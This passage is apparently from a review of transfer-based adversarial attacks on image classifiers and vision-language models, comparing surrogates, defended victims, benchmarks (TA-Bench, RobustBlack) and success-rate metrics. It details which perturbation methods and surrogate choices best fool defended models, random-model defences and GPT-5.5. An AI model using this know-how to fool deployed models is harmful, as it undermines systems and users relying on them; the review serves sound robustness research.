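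Its tests used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three victims: ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The strongest of seven attacks was OPS, which transforms the image before computing gradients. Its average success rate was 71.9% with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 14.3% with a budget of 4/255. A targeted version averaged 11.7% at 16/255. The attacks mostly still fooled the surrogate, so they had not failed altogether.

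This shows that published success rates depend heavily on a large perturbation budget, but it doesn't show that larger perturbations work by spoiling the image. With the same budget of 16/255, PGD fooled ViT-B on only 3.0% of images, compared with 65.0% for OPS. Inkawhich and colleagues' random noise of that size also did little harm, so the pattern of the perturbation clearly matters a lot. OPS may have found a pattern that damages images for any model, or one that exploits a weakness the models share, but we can't tell which from success rates alone.

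### Victims trained to resist attacks

Transfer success drops most sharply against adversarially trained victim models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks. The other four also query the victim and use its outputs, which makes them stronger than pure transfer attacks.

The first two victims were ResNet-50 models, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. All but two of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on the normal model, and none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one. The success rate of LGV, one of the best transfer attacks, which trains the surrogate further to collect several versions of it, fell from 87.39% to 2.17%. Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rates by about three percentage points at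 most.

Djilani and colleagues tested nine defended models (eight defences, according to the paper's abstract) from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their resistance to white-box attacks. Against a hardened Swin-L, the strongest model in the test, no transfer attack succeeded on more than 1.2% of images. AutoAttack, the standard set of white-box attacks used for the ranking, succeeded on 26%. Models that did well against AutoAttack mostly did well against the other attacks too. One exception, a model that combined a hardened network with an ordinary one, ranked second against AutoAttack but did worse against several transfer attacks than models ranked far below it. The researchers suspect that images made on ordinary surrogates fooled its ordinary network.

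Djilani and colleagues used only ordinary models as surrogates in these first two experiments. They next used hardened surrogates, which raised success against hardened victims by 6.42 percentage points on average. Against the Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which uses several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each after querying the victim, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. The new surrogates for BASES included a Swin-B trained with the same recipe as the victim, so the higher figure partly reflects the similarity between the two models.

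Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in a study of nine attacks and 181 models. On ImageNet, also at 4/255, the most damaging attack from ordinary surrogates reduced the average accuracy of 17 defended victims by 3.67 points. With a defended surrogate, the largest reduction was 8.15 points. They estimate that benchmarks using only ordinary surrogates understate the damage to defended ImageNet models by a factor of 2.15. Testing only with ordinary surrogates can therefore overstate transfer to ordinary victims while understating it for defended ones.

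Studies disagree about whether hardened surrogates also work better against ordinary victims:

| Study | Budget | Result on ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | Hardened surrogates succeed less often, by 35 points on average |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 4/255 | Defended surrogates reduce accuracy by 25 points less |
| *Defense That Attacks* | 16/255 | Hardened surrogates leave 26.6% accuracy, ordinary ones 32.9% |
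| *Shared Vulnerabilities* | 16/255 | PGD averages 78.5% from a hardened Swin-B; from an ordinary ResNet-50, 6.2% |

The most obvious explanation is the budget. Hardened models tend to need larger changes before they make mistakes, so an attack on one may achieve little within 4/255 but produce a widely effective pattern within 16/255. But the studies also used different models and attacks. *Defense That Attacks*, for example, hardened its 36 models with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies only the budget.

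Djilani and colleagues show that adversarial training blocks many transfer attacks, but they didn't test CLIP or other foundation models. Their finding is little help in judging how well a large pretrained model resists these attacks if it hasn't had such training.

### DINOv2 as a victim

Some of the lowest recent transfer success rates for large pretrained encoders come from detectors of AI-generated images. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) built detectors from three frozen encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, adding a small trained head to each that labels an image real or fake. The attacker knows the encoder but not the head, so they train a substitute head to place images near CLIP's text vectors for "this image is real" or "this image is fake". They then use PGD, with 14 steps and a budget of 8/255, to push an image towards the wrong label.

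When the surrogate and the victim used the same encoder, the attack succeeded on 100% of images for CLIP, 99% for Swin and 56% for DINOv2, counting only images the detector had classified correctly. The attack transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time. Images made on CLIP or Swin succeeded only 8–10% of the time against DINOv2, while those made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against CLIP and 28% against Swin.

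This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Inkawhich and colleagues that images made on two CLIP models cut DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds to 38.1%. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Inkawhich and colleagues | Musso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's task | Name the breed of a cat or dog | Decide whether an image is real or fake |
| Surrogates | Two CLIP models | One encoder |
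| Budget and steps | 16/255, 20 steps | 8/255, 14 steps |
| Additions to the basic attack | Momentum, random resizing and others | None |
| Aim of the attack | Move the features away from the original | Move the features towards the wrong label |
| Victim's head | Linear or nearest-neighbour | Two layers |

The head is the least likely explanation. Inkawhich and colleagues got similar results with both of the heads they used. Musso and colleagues found that the number of layers in a CLIP detector's head (one, two or three) hardly affected their attack, although they checked this only with a matching encoder.

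The task probably matters more. Moving an image's features far from their starting point will usually change the predicted breed, because there are dozens of wrong answers. When there are only two answers, the features have to cross one particular boundary. Musso and colleagues also tried an attack that only moves the features away from the original. It succeeded on just 50% of images for CLIP and 28% for DINOv2, even though the attacker had the victim's exact encoder. CLIP and DINOv2 may also represent cats and dogs similarly but differ in how they represent the faint traces an image generator leaves.

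The weakness of the attack is another likely cause. Musso and colleagues used half the budget, a single surrogate and none of the usual aids to transfer. Even their white-box PGD attack fooled the DINOv2 detector on only 62% of images. They suggest that DINOv2's training makes its gradients less useful to an attacker, and they credit its register tokens, extra inputs that reduce artefacts in the model's attention. But Pulfer and colleagues' 50-step attack reduced a small DINOv2 model's classification accuracy almost to zero, so the encoder isn't hard to attack in general. Musso and colleagues' 14 steps may have been too few, or the real-or-fake decision may be harder to change.

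A weak attack can't explain the whole gap, however. For the DINOv2 detector, dividing the transfer rates of 8–10% by the white-box rate of 62% gives 13–16%. The same calculation for the CLIP detector, using images from Swin and a white-box rate of 100%, gives about 56%. DINOv2 therefore still looks much harder to attack from another encoder. Running Inkawhich and colleagues' attack on these detectors, or Musso and colleagues' attack on a pet classifier, would help separate the effect of the task from that of the attack.

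### What a low rate can prove

Critics of this view reply that low transfer from a weak or distant surrogate doesn't make a victim safe. Take a set of images that a victim classifies correctly, and let V be the share of them for which at least one altered version within the budget would fool it. A transfer attack tries a single altered version of each image. Every success is an image that already counts towards V, so for any surrogate s and any attack a:

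ASR(s, a) ≤ V

An attack's success rate is a lower bound on V. Even when the rate is low, V could be high, because a better surrogate or attack might find altered versions that this one missed.

Mahmood and colleagues' results show how large the gap can be. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 18.8% of the time, which proves only that V is at least 18.8%. Using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate raises that minimum to 89.1%. White-box PGD at the same budget reduced ViT-L/16's accuracy to 0.0%. ViT-L/16 had no real resistance, and the low rate from ResNet-50 reflected a poor choice of surrogate.

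Mahmood and colleagues also tried to use low transfer as a defence, by choosing at random between a ViT-L/16 and a BiT-152x4 for each image. An attack made on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT model 26.3% of the time, so it should succeed on (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of images. But when they combined the gradients of both models in one attack, it succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. A single image could fool both models even though attacks transferred poorly between them. The combined attack needed the weights of both models, and the defence did much better against an attacker who could only query it.

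How misleading the published rates are therefore depends on how much the attacker knows. The sceptics are right that older figures are far too high for an attacker who has one convolutional surrogate and no idea what the victim is. Real attackers may be better placed, because they can often guess the victim's encoder and can combine several surrogates. Yu and colleagues made each image on a single surrogate, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* deliberately excluded attacks that use more than one. The sceptics' case is strongest for adversarially trained victims, against which attacks with up to ten ordinary surrogates, and even feedback from the victim, rarely succeeded at 4/255.

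## The view that most published comparisons are unfair

A third group of researchers objects to how papers produce success rates. Someone who proposes a new attack often gives it better image augmentation, more gradient computations or more careful tuning than the older attacks it beats. The new attack then gets credit for the extra effort. This also distorts the ranking of victim models, because a model tested only against weak attacks looks more resistant than one tested against strong ones.

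Results from Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark show how a change of attack can reverse the order of two victims. With images made on ResNet-50, the plain momentum attack fooled a Swin transformer 28.1% of the time and an adversarially trained model 40.6% of the time, so Swin looked safer. MEF, a much stronger attack, looks for altered images whose close neighbours also have a high loss. It fooled Swin 88.3% of the time and the adversarially trained model only 47.6%. (The formula also counts images that a victim gets wrong without any attack, which probably inflates both figures for the adversarially trained model.)

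### The same method on two back-ends

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark that implements more than 30 attack methods to compare them on equal terms. Ten models, including ResNet-50, several vision transformers and an MLP-Mixer, served as both surrogates and victims, and 15 more served only as victims. The iterative attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images that the victims all classified correctly. The main score is the victims' average accuracy under attack over all ten surrogates, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

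One of the methods was NAA, which estimates how much each internal feature of the surrogate contributes to its output and then suppresses those that contribute most. Adding NAA to a plain I-FGSM back-end cut the victims' average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the lowest of any method that changes how the attack computes its gradients.

Li and colleagues then tried many combinations of augmentations and update rules to find a better back-end. The best one adds random noise to the image at each step, drops some patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the image, and uses a variant of momentum. This back-end alone lowered average accuracy to 42.42%. NAA had previously led by 19 points, but adding it to the new back-end gave nearly the same accuracy, 42.60%.

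| Method | What it does to the surrogate's features | Accuracy, plain I-FGSM | Accuracy, stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end alone | Nothing | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | Pushes them away from the original in every layer | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| FIA | Disrupts those that matter most to the answer | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| ILA++ | Pushes one layer's features in directions linked to the loss | 79.85% | 41.50% |
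| NAA | Suppresses those that contribute most to the output | 72.65% | 42.60% |

The averages combine results that vary by surrogate. On the stronger back-end, NAA still helped when the surrogate was an MLP-Mixer, lowering accuracy from 46.60% to 41.28%, but it made the attack slightly worse when the surrogate was ResNet-50, raising accuracy from 35.70% to 38.04%. NAA may mostly duplicate what good augmentation already achieves, which would make it redundant in a strong attack but still useful in a weak one.

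Methods that retrain the surrogate changed places even more dramatically. These figures all use ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Change to the surrogate | Accuracy, plain I-FGSM | Accuracy, stronger back-end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| RFA (adversarial training) | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| DRA (fine-tuning to push altered images away from the natural data) | 48.55% | 51.10% |
| MoreBayesian (sampling many versions of the surrogate) | 63.40% | 27.09% |
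| LGV (collecting versions during further training) | 74.84% | 31.82% |

The two methods that performed best with I-FGSM, the plain back-end, performed worst with the stronger one. There, an attacker would have done better to leave the surrogate unmodified. Someone who tested only with I-FGSM would therefore have recommended the wrong method.

Some advantages remained on the stronger back-end. With EfficientNetV2 as the surrogate, the skip gradient method reduced accuracy from 52.98% to 27.82%. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, the self-ensemble method, which treats the successive blocks of a vision transformer as separate classifiers, reduced accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61%. So some attacks can be better than others even if the unfairness objection is right, but a gain over a weak back-end is poor evidence that a method will improve a strong one.

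### Extra gradients in disguise

Three other methods in TA-Bench (IR, VT and TAIG) owed their apparent success to computing more gradients. Each averages the gradients of several altered copies of the image at every step, while the attacks they had beaten often used just one gradient. VT, for instance, computes 20 extra gradients per step.

VT stands for variance tuning. Wang and colleagues define the "variance" V(x) as the difference between the average gradient around an image and the gradient at the image itself:

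V(x) = E[∇L(f(x′), y)] − ∇L(f(x), y)

Here E is the average over randomly altered copies x′ close to x. The attack then adds V(x) to the ordinary gradient before it applies momentum. But the ordinary gradient cancels out:

∇L(f(x), y) + V(x) = E[∇L(f(x′), y)]

All that remains is the average gradient over noisy copies, which is simply augmentation with noise. (If the code takes V from the previous step, the terms cancel only approximately.)

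Li and colleagues compared each of the three methods with a baseline that used the same augmentation and number of gradient computations per step, but not the method's special idea. All three baselines did better than the methods. Li and colleagues concluded that the augmentation and averaging may explain most of the methods' success. IR, for example, is meant to work by reducing interactions between different parts of the perturbation, but in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, its success rates were within 1.5 percentage points of the plain momentum attack on every victim.

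Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, had already found a similar problem among augmentation methods. Papers had often compared these methods using different numbers of altered copies. Zhao and colleagues gave five methods the same number of copies, trying 1, 5 and 20. The oldest, input diversity, came first in every case, ahead of VT and Admix, a 2021 method that mixes in pictures from other classes. All five improved with more copies, so some of the progress reported since 2019 may have come from using more of them. However, the researchers made the images on one convolutional network, Inception v3, and tested them on three others, so the order might differ for transformers.

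### What each attacker knows

Comparisons can also be unfair because the attackers have different information. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows and can do. They used four axes:

| Axis | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Queries to the victim before the final attempt | None, or some |
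| What the victim returns to a query | The label only, the top few scores, or all scores |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the victim's training data | None, partial, or complete |
| Amount of data the attacker has | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

Suya and colleagues also recorded whether the attacker can download pretrained models. Pure transfer attacks make no queries to the victim, and most published ones assume that the attacker's training data overlaps completely with the victim's, typically because the surrogate and the victim were both trained on ImageNet. They found no attacks designed for someone who has plenty of data that overlaps only partly with the victim's, or not at all, though this is probably the usual position of someone attacking a commercial model. Data overlap also affects comparisons between victims. If a surrogate trained on ImageNet transfers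 better to an ImageNet classifier than to a CLIP model, the cause may be that the surrogate shares the classifier's training data, rather than that CLIP is more resistant.

To show how much this matters, Suya and colleagues re-examined a published finding that an attack called ODS-RGF needs fewer queries to the victim than the older Square Attack. ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose which changes to try on the victim, while the Square Attack makes random changes and uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates. Their version first makes adversarial images on the surrogates and tries them on the victim, then runs the Square Attack only on the images that failed.

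| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With a simple addition, the old attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as the method that had supposedly beaten it. The original comparison did not separate the benefit of the new idea from the benefit of simply having surrogates.

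### Steps or seconds

Most papers try to make comparisons fair by running every attack for the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because attackers care about time and cost, and a single step of one attack can take many times as long as a step of another. They would give each attack the same running time.

Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks against DenseNet-201, using four surrogates at once and 100 images. They ran each attack for 100 steps, where papers testing targeted attacks had typically stopped at 40, and then separately for 30 minutes per batch of five images. At equal steps, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient using information from different parts of the image. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better at equal running times.

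The usual limit on steps had also hidden how strong MIDI-FGSM was. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, which still took less time than 40 steps of the slower Admix attack. A victim model that looked fairly resistant after 40 steps could look very vulnerable if the attack ran a few minutes longer.

More steps don't always help, however. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted momentum attacks converged within about 10 steps and sometimes got worse after that. Running every attack for 10 steps would favour these attacks over slower ones, and running every attack for 100 could penalise them.

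### New attacks and old baselines in 2026

Wang and colleagues' benchmark suggests that the problem has persisted. They tested more than 100 attacks under the same settings. In each of three categories, a large share of the later untargeted methods scored below an older or simpler baseline:

| Category | Baseline and its average success rate | Later methods that score lower | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
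| Changes to the gradient or update rule | VMI-FGSM (VT with momentum), 52.7% | 10 of 21 | MEF, 77.5% |
| Image transformations | DEM (several resized copies), 68.1% | 7 of 15 | OPS, 91.2% |
| Several surrogates | Averaging the surrogates, 66.8% | 5 of 7 | MBA (the MoreBayesian method), 74.1% |

These averages include the surrogates themselves, which raises every average. Two of the later methods that Wang and colleagues single out, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. AI-FGTM did worse than the plain momentum attack from 2017, which averaged 38.3%. NAA added to the momentum attack averaged 40.5%, a gain of only about two points.

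Wang and colleagues take results like these as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons. But VMI-FGSM isn't a neutral baseline either. It computes many gradients at each step, while AI-FGTM computes one, which may be why AI-FGTM lost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that many recent attacks gain strength by computing more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. Their own rankings hold the number of steps constant, but not the number of gradients.

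The results for several surrogates also fit poorly with their conclusion that methods which adjust each surrogate's weight, or make the surrogates' gradients agree better, beat simple averaging. In their table, one such method (AdaEA) beats averaging by 0.3 points, but three others (SVRE, SMER and CWA) do worse by 0.6 to 7.1 points.

L2T, which learns a new combination of transformations at each step, had the highest average among the image transformations in targeted attacks. It scored 56.6%, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. The best of the four methods designed for targeted attacks scored 41.3%.

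Some rankings still seem to depend on the back-end. On Wang and colleagues' momentum back-end, DRA averaged 86.4%, ahead of the MoreBayesian method at 74.1% and LGV at 58.8%. TA-Bench ranked the three in the same order on I-FGSM, but DRA came last on the stronger back-end. The two benchmarks also differ in budgets and victims, and Wang and colleagues' averages include five defences, on which DRA does especially well. Even so, a reader choosing which surrogate to train would reach opposite conclusions from two careful benchmarks.

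Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only within a category, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. They point out that some papers made a new image transformation look good by comparing it with gradient methods, which are usually weaker. However, NAA would have ranked first in TA-Bench's first test if it had been compared only with other feature-based methods. Li and colleagues found its weakness only when they combined it with strong augmentation from another category.

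### Attacks on vision-language models

The debate has now reached models that match images with text. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three attacks that change both a picture and one word of its caption so that the victim model no longer matches them. All three alter the caption, then the image, then start again from the original caption and alter it a second time.

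Ren and colleagues tested whether the third and last stage helps by removing it from SGA, the oldest of the attacks, with ALBEF as the surrogate model. The attack became weaker against ALBEF, but its success rate against a CLIP model with a vision transformer rose from 32.39% to 35.71%. An attack counted as successful when a caption that had been the top match for its image no longer was. The third stage seems to fit the attack too closely to the surrogate.

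The evidence is weaker for the other two attacks. Across three victims and four measures of success, removing the third stage improved SGA in 11 of 12 comparisons, the Diverse Region Attack in 9 and SA-AET in 7. Ren and colleagues report that removing it helps all three on average, but the figures for SA-AET average out to a loss of about a third of a point. The figures do support the conclusion that the third stage adds computation for little or no gain.

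Their own attack, SimVLA, drops the third stage and uses the image to choose which word to change. It also uses a newer optimizer, MIM-PGIA, which could have given it the same kind of unfair advantage that other papers gave their methods. Ren and colleagues checked this by adding the optimizer to the older attacks and removing it from SimVLA. The first two columns of figures show results on CLIP, and the last shows results on GPT-5.5, which had to classify image-caption pairs as matching or not.

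| Attack | CLIP, without MIM-PGIA | CLIP, with MIM-PGIA | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA (2023) | 32.39% | 34.11% | 41.03% |
| Diverse Region Attack (2024) | 36.69% | 35.45% | 19.57% |
| SA-AET (2025) | 37.81% | 38.16% | 19.24% |
| SimVLA (2026) | 50.67% | 52.52% | 45.16% |

SimVLA kept its lead in the test where NAA had lost its own. The two attacks that followed SGA both beat it against CLIP, but against GPT-5.5 (last column) each did less than half as well as SGA. Researchers had measured progress mainly on the same four models, and these results suggest that some of it didn't carry over to other victim models.

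### Tuning an attack on its victims

Attacks have many settings, such as the number of steps, the strength of each augmentation and the layer whose features they disrupt. If researchers try several values and keep the one that fools the victim most often, they have used information that a transfer attacker doesn't have. Each trial involves querying the victim, so under Suya and colleagues' classification the attack uses queries, even if the final images go to the victim only once.

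Choosing the best result also inflates the success rate by chance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 40%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 43% on average with 1,000 images, and about 49% with 100. In practice the errors are correlated because researchers test every setting on the same images, so the inflation is smaller. Retesting the chosen settings on fresh images would remove it, but those settings may still suit only this particular victim.

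TA-Bench reduces the bias that comes from tuning on the test victims, but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues tuned the methods on 500 separate images, but with the same ten models they used as victims in the main test. When they repeated the comparison on the 15 extra victims, their conclusions held, except that a different combination of method and surrogate came first. Ren and colleagues similarly plot how three of SimVLA's settings affect its success on the same CLIP model and dataset as in the table above. SimVLA's results on GPT-5.5 and other models are therefore better evidence of its strength.

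Even the choice of when to stop an attack can depend on the victim. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the victim kept rising long afterwards. But against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at around ten steps, even though the surrogates' loss kept increasing. An attacker without access to the victim could not have known to stop there. Reporting the peak therefore means using the victim to choose the number of steps.

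Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, argue that this problem affects most targeted attacks. Some methods train on the victim's own training data, and others that claim to need no data still use the victim's answers for design and tuning. Liu and colleagues propose tuning on the surrogate alone. They run a candidate attack on the surrogate, then put simple transformations such as rotations or colour changes in front of the same surrogate and treat each combination as a stand-in victim. An attack that still works on these stand-ins is more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

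The attack they designed this way reached an average targeted success rate of 83.0%, 14.2 points above the best earlier transformation method, and took about a quarter of the time. So following the rules doesn't have to make an attack weak. But the stand-ins share all the surrogate's weights, so they can't reveal quirks that only a different model would expose.

### Whether equal compute is fair

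Critics of this view can reply that equal effort is hard to define. Comparing methods at equal steps, equal gradients or equal time can produce a different winner each time, and none of these measures is obviously right. Suya and colleagues concede that running time depends on the hardware. A large graphics card can compute gradients for 20 copies of an image side by side, but it can't do the same with 20 successive steps, because each step needs the result of the last. A method that averages over many copies therefore looks faster on better equipment. Ren and colleagues report 2,873 seconds for SimVLA and 8,040 for SA-AET, but these times aren't directly comparable because they ran SA-AET on a different card with twice the memory.

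It is also unclear how to count preparation time. According to *S4ST*, the M3D method needs about ten hours and 50,000 images to train a generator for each target class, after which each new adversarial image takes one pass through the generator. The paper's own attack needs no such training and takes 1.45 seconds per image. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so M3D would start to save time only after about 25,000 images with the same target. In a comparison on 1,000 images, M3D therefore looks slow if training time is counted and very fast if it is left out.

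Attackers also face different limits. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that query the victim model and see only its predicted label. The attack based on Bayesian optimization did better when the attacker could make few queries, while RayS did better when they measured running time on the attacker's computer. Both rankings are valid, since someone worried about detection would choose the Bayesian attack and someone with a slow computer would choose RayS.

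Li and colleagues' stronger back-end isn't neutral either. They chose it by testing many combinations on their own victims, with each component at its default settings. Adding Admix, which helps a simpler attack, made the winning combination worse, raising victim accuracy from 42.42% to 44.11%. They suggest that the combined changes distort the image too much. A method can therefore fail on this back-end because it clashes with another component, and might do well on an equally strong back-end built differently.

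These objections matter most for ranking attacks, where the aim is to find out which idea is responsible for an attack's success. When the aim is to rank victim models instead, there is no reason to exclude a slow attack that succeeds more often, since a success rate is only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. The comparison would be unfair if the attack were run against one victim and not another, or tuned on only one of them.

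## Which images are counted and what counts as a success

Two researchers can run the same attack on the same victim model and report different success rates because they count different images. Almost every victim model misclassifies some unmodified images. Some papers count these as successes for the attacker. Others exclude them, and some exclude any image that even one of the tested models misclassifies before the attack.

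### Four measures

In the formulas below, xᵢ is one of N original images, yᵢ is its label, x′ᵢ is the altered version and f is the victim. The sign # means the number of images that meet a condition.

Wang and colleagues divide the victim's errors by all the attacked images:

error rate = #{f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / N

This is simply 100% minus accuracy under attack. A tester who wants to exclude the victim's ordinary mistakes can instead divide by the images that this victim got right before the attack:

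flip rate = #{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / #{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

Yu and colleagues divide by the altered images that fooled the surrogate s:

fooling rate = #{s(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / #{s(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues use only the set C of images that all the victims classify correctly before the attack, and they report accuracy:

shared-set accuracy = #{i in C with f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ} / #C

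They explain that a reasonable ASR often requires every victim to classify the original images correctly, which makes it awkward to add victims later because the images would have to be chosen again. Reporting accuracy avoids this problem. But if a new victim misclassifies 10% of C without any attack, its accuracy starts at 90%, so readers still need its clean accuracy to interpret the result.

The fooling rate suits an attacker who checks each image on their own surrogate and sends only the ones that work. But it can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on 20 images out of 1,000, and 16 of those also fool the victim, its fooling rate is 80%. Another attack that fools the surrogate on all 1,000 images and the victim on 500 has a fooling rate of 50%, even though it fools the victim about 30 times as often.

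Most of the attacks in Yu and colleagues' study fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, so it hardly matters whether their success rates are divided by all images or only by those that fooled the surrogate. The exception among the attacks from ResNet-50 is IR, which fooled the surrogate on 4,642 of 5,000 images (92.84%). The formula divides by those 4,642, but the published rates for IR seem to be shares of all 5,000, because every one is an exact multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000. Against DenseNet-121, the published rate is 77.18%, or 3,859 images. Dividing by 4,642 instead could give a rate as high as 83.1%.

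### When the victim is wrong before the attack

Suppose two victim models have clean accuracies of 57% and 85% on the same 1,000 images, and an attack turns 20% of each model's correct answers into wrong ones.

| | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 430 | 150 |
| Right before the attack | 570 | 850 |
| Flipped by the attack | 114 | 170 |
| Wrong after the attack | 544 | 320 |
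| Error rate | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |

By error rate, A looks far more vulnerable, but the attack did the same proportional damage to both. With clean accuracy a and flip rate r, the calculation is:

error rate = (1 − a) + a · r

This assumes that no wrong answer becomes correct under attack. If the perturbation corrected 10% of the wrong answers, the error rates would fall slightly, to 50.1% and 30.5%.

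The error rate can even rank two victims in the wrong order. If the attack flipped 40% of B's correct answers, B's error rate would rise to 49%, still below A's 54.4%, even though B would lose correct answers at twice A's rate.

A gap of this size between victims is realistic. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi tested 41 models on the same 5,000 validation images. Clean accuracy ranged from 56.88% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 85.68% for BEiT, a vision transformer. Clean accuracy can also help a reader check which images a reported rate counts. *NAT* reports "fooling rates" for 40 versions of its attack, and the lowest for AlexNet is 38.04%. AlexNet misclassifies 43.12% of the original images, so these rates can't be errors over all images unless the attack corrected many of those mistakes.

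In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained model's ordinary mistakes seem to be counted as successful attacks. Its error rate stays close to 40% under attacks of very different strength. The benchmark doesn't give the model's clean accuracy, but it cites *Fast is better than free* (2020), which reports clean accuracy on ImageNet of 60.90% for a model trained against perturbations of 2/255 and 55.45% for one trained at 4/255. The first figure means a clean error rate of 39.1%, which the last column below uses to estimate the flip rate.

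| Attack | Average error rate, all 13 models | Error rate, adversarially trained model | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 39.7% | 1% |
| Momentum | 38.3% | 40.6% | 2% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 47.6% | 14% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 60.9% | 36% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 70.8% | 52% |

The model would probably have made nearly all of its errors under I-FGSM even without the attack, but OPS and DRA cause many new ones.

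The estimates are rough because Wang and colleagues don't say which version of the model they used, and their 1,000 images aren't from the ImageNet validation set. One attack in the benchmark left the error rate at 38.4%, so the clean error rate on these images is probably a little below 39.1%. The version trained at 4/255 has a clean error rate of 44.6% on the validation set, so it would match these results only if the benchmark's images are easier. Wang and colleagues define a "benign sample" as an image that networks classify correctly. If every victim had classified all the clean images correctly, the error rate and the flip rate would be identical, but the flat results around 40% suggest that this victim did not.

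With this correction, the adversarially trained model was probably more resistant than the Swin transformer even under the momentum attack, where Swin had looked safer with an error rate of 28.1%. Swin's error rate was as low as 8.4% under one of the other attacks, so its clean error rate is probably no higher than that. If so, the momentum attack flipped at least 21% of Swin's correct answers, compared with about 2% for the adversarially trained model. The order seemed to reverse under a stronger attack because the error rates included the adversarially trained model's ordinary mistakes.

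This problem affects rankings of attacks less, because every attack on a given victim starts from the same ordinary errors, which raise all the scores. But those errors shrink the relative differences between attacks. On the adversarially trained model, MEF's error rate is only 1.2 times that of I-FGSM, while its estimated flip rate is about 14 times as high.

Yu and colleagues' study may have a milder version of the problem, because they checked the original images only on the seven surrogates, not on the other 11 victims. A spiking version of ResNet-34 misclassified 53.80% of the images that PGD made on ResNet-50 and 57.32% of those made on ViT-B/16. The rates for DenseNet-121 were 49.04% and 11.40%. When a rate barely depends on the surrogate, as with the spiking model, some of it may be ordinary error, and measuring how much requires the victim's clean accuracy on the same images.

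### Keeping only the images that every victim gets right

The flip rate excludes ordinary errors, but it tests each victim on a different set of images. In the worked example, the tester would judge A on 570 images and B on 850, and B's set would probably include many harder ones. The tester can solve this by using only the images that both models get right. Mahmood and colleagues did this for each pair of models, and Li and colleagues did it for all their victims at once.

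The drawback of keeping only images that every model classifies correctly is that these images are unusually easy. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough idea of how many images such a filter removes. The paper used six models to propose new labels for the 50,000 validation images, and all six agreed with the original label on 25,111, about half. The models could propose more than one label per image, so this was probably a stricter test than getting the top answer right. If six models were each 80% accurate and their errors were independent, only 26% of images would pass. More pass in practice because models tend to fail on the same images, which also means that the images that pass aren't a random sample.

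Easy images are probably harder to attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found that attacks succeed more often when the main object is small or has little texture. They score an image by finding the main object, measuring the strength of the edges inside it and averaging over the whole image:

OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (k ∗ x)‖₁ / (C · H · W)

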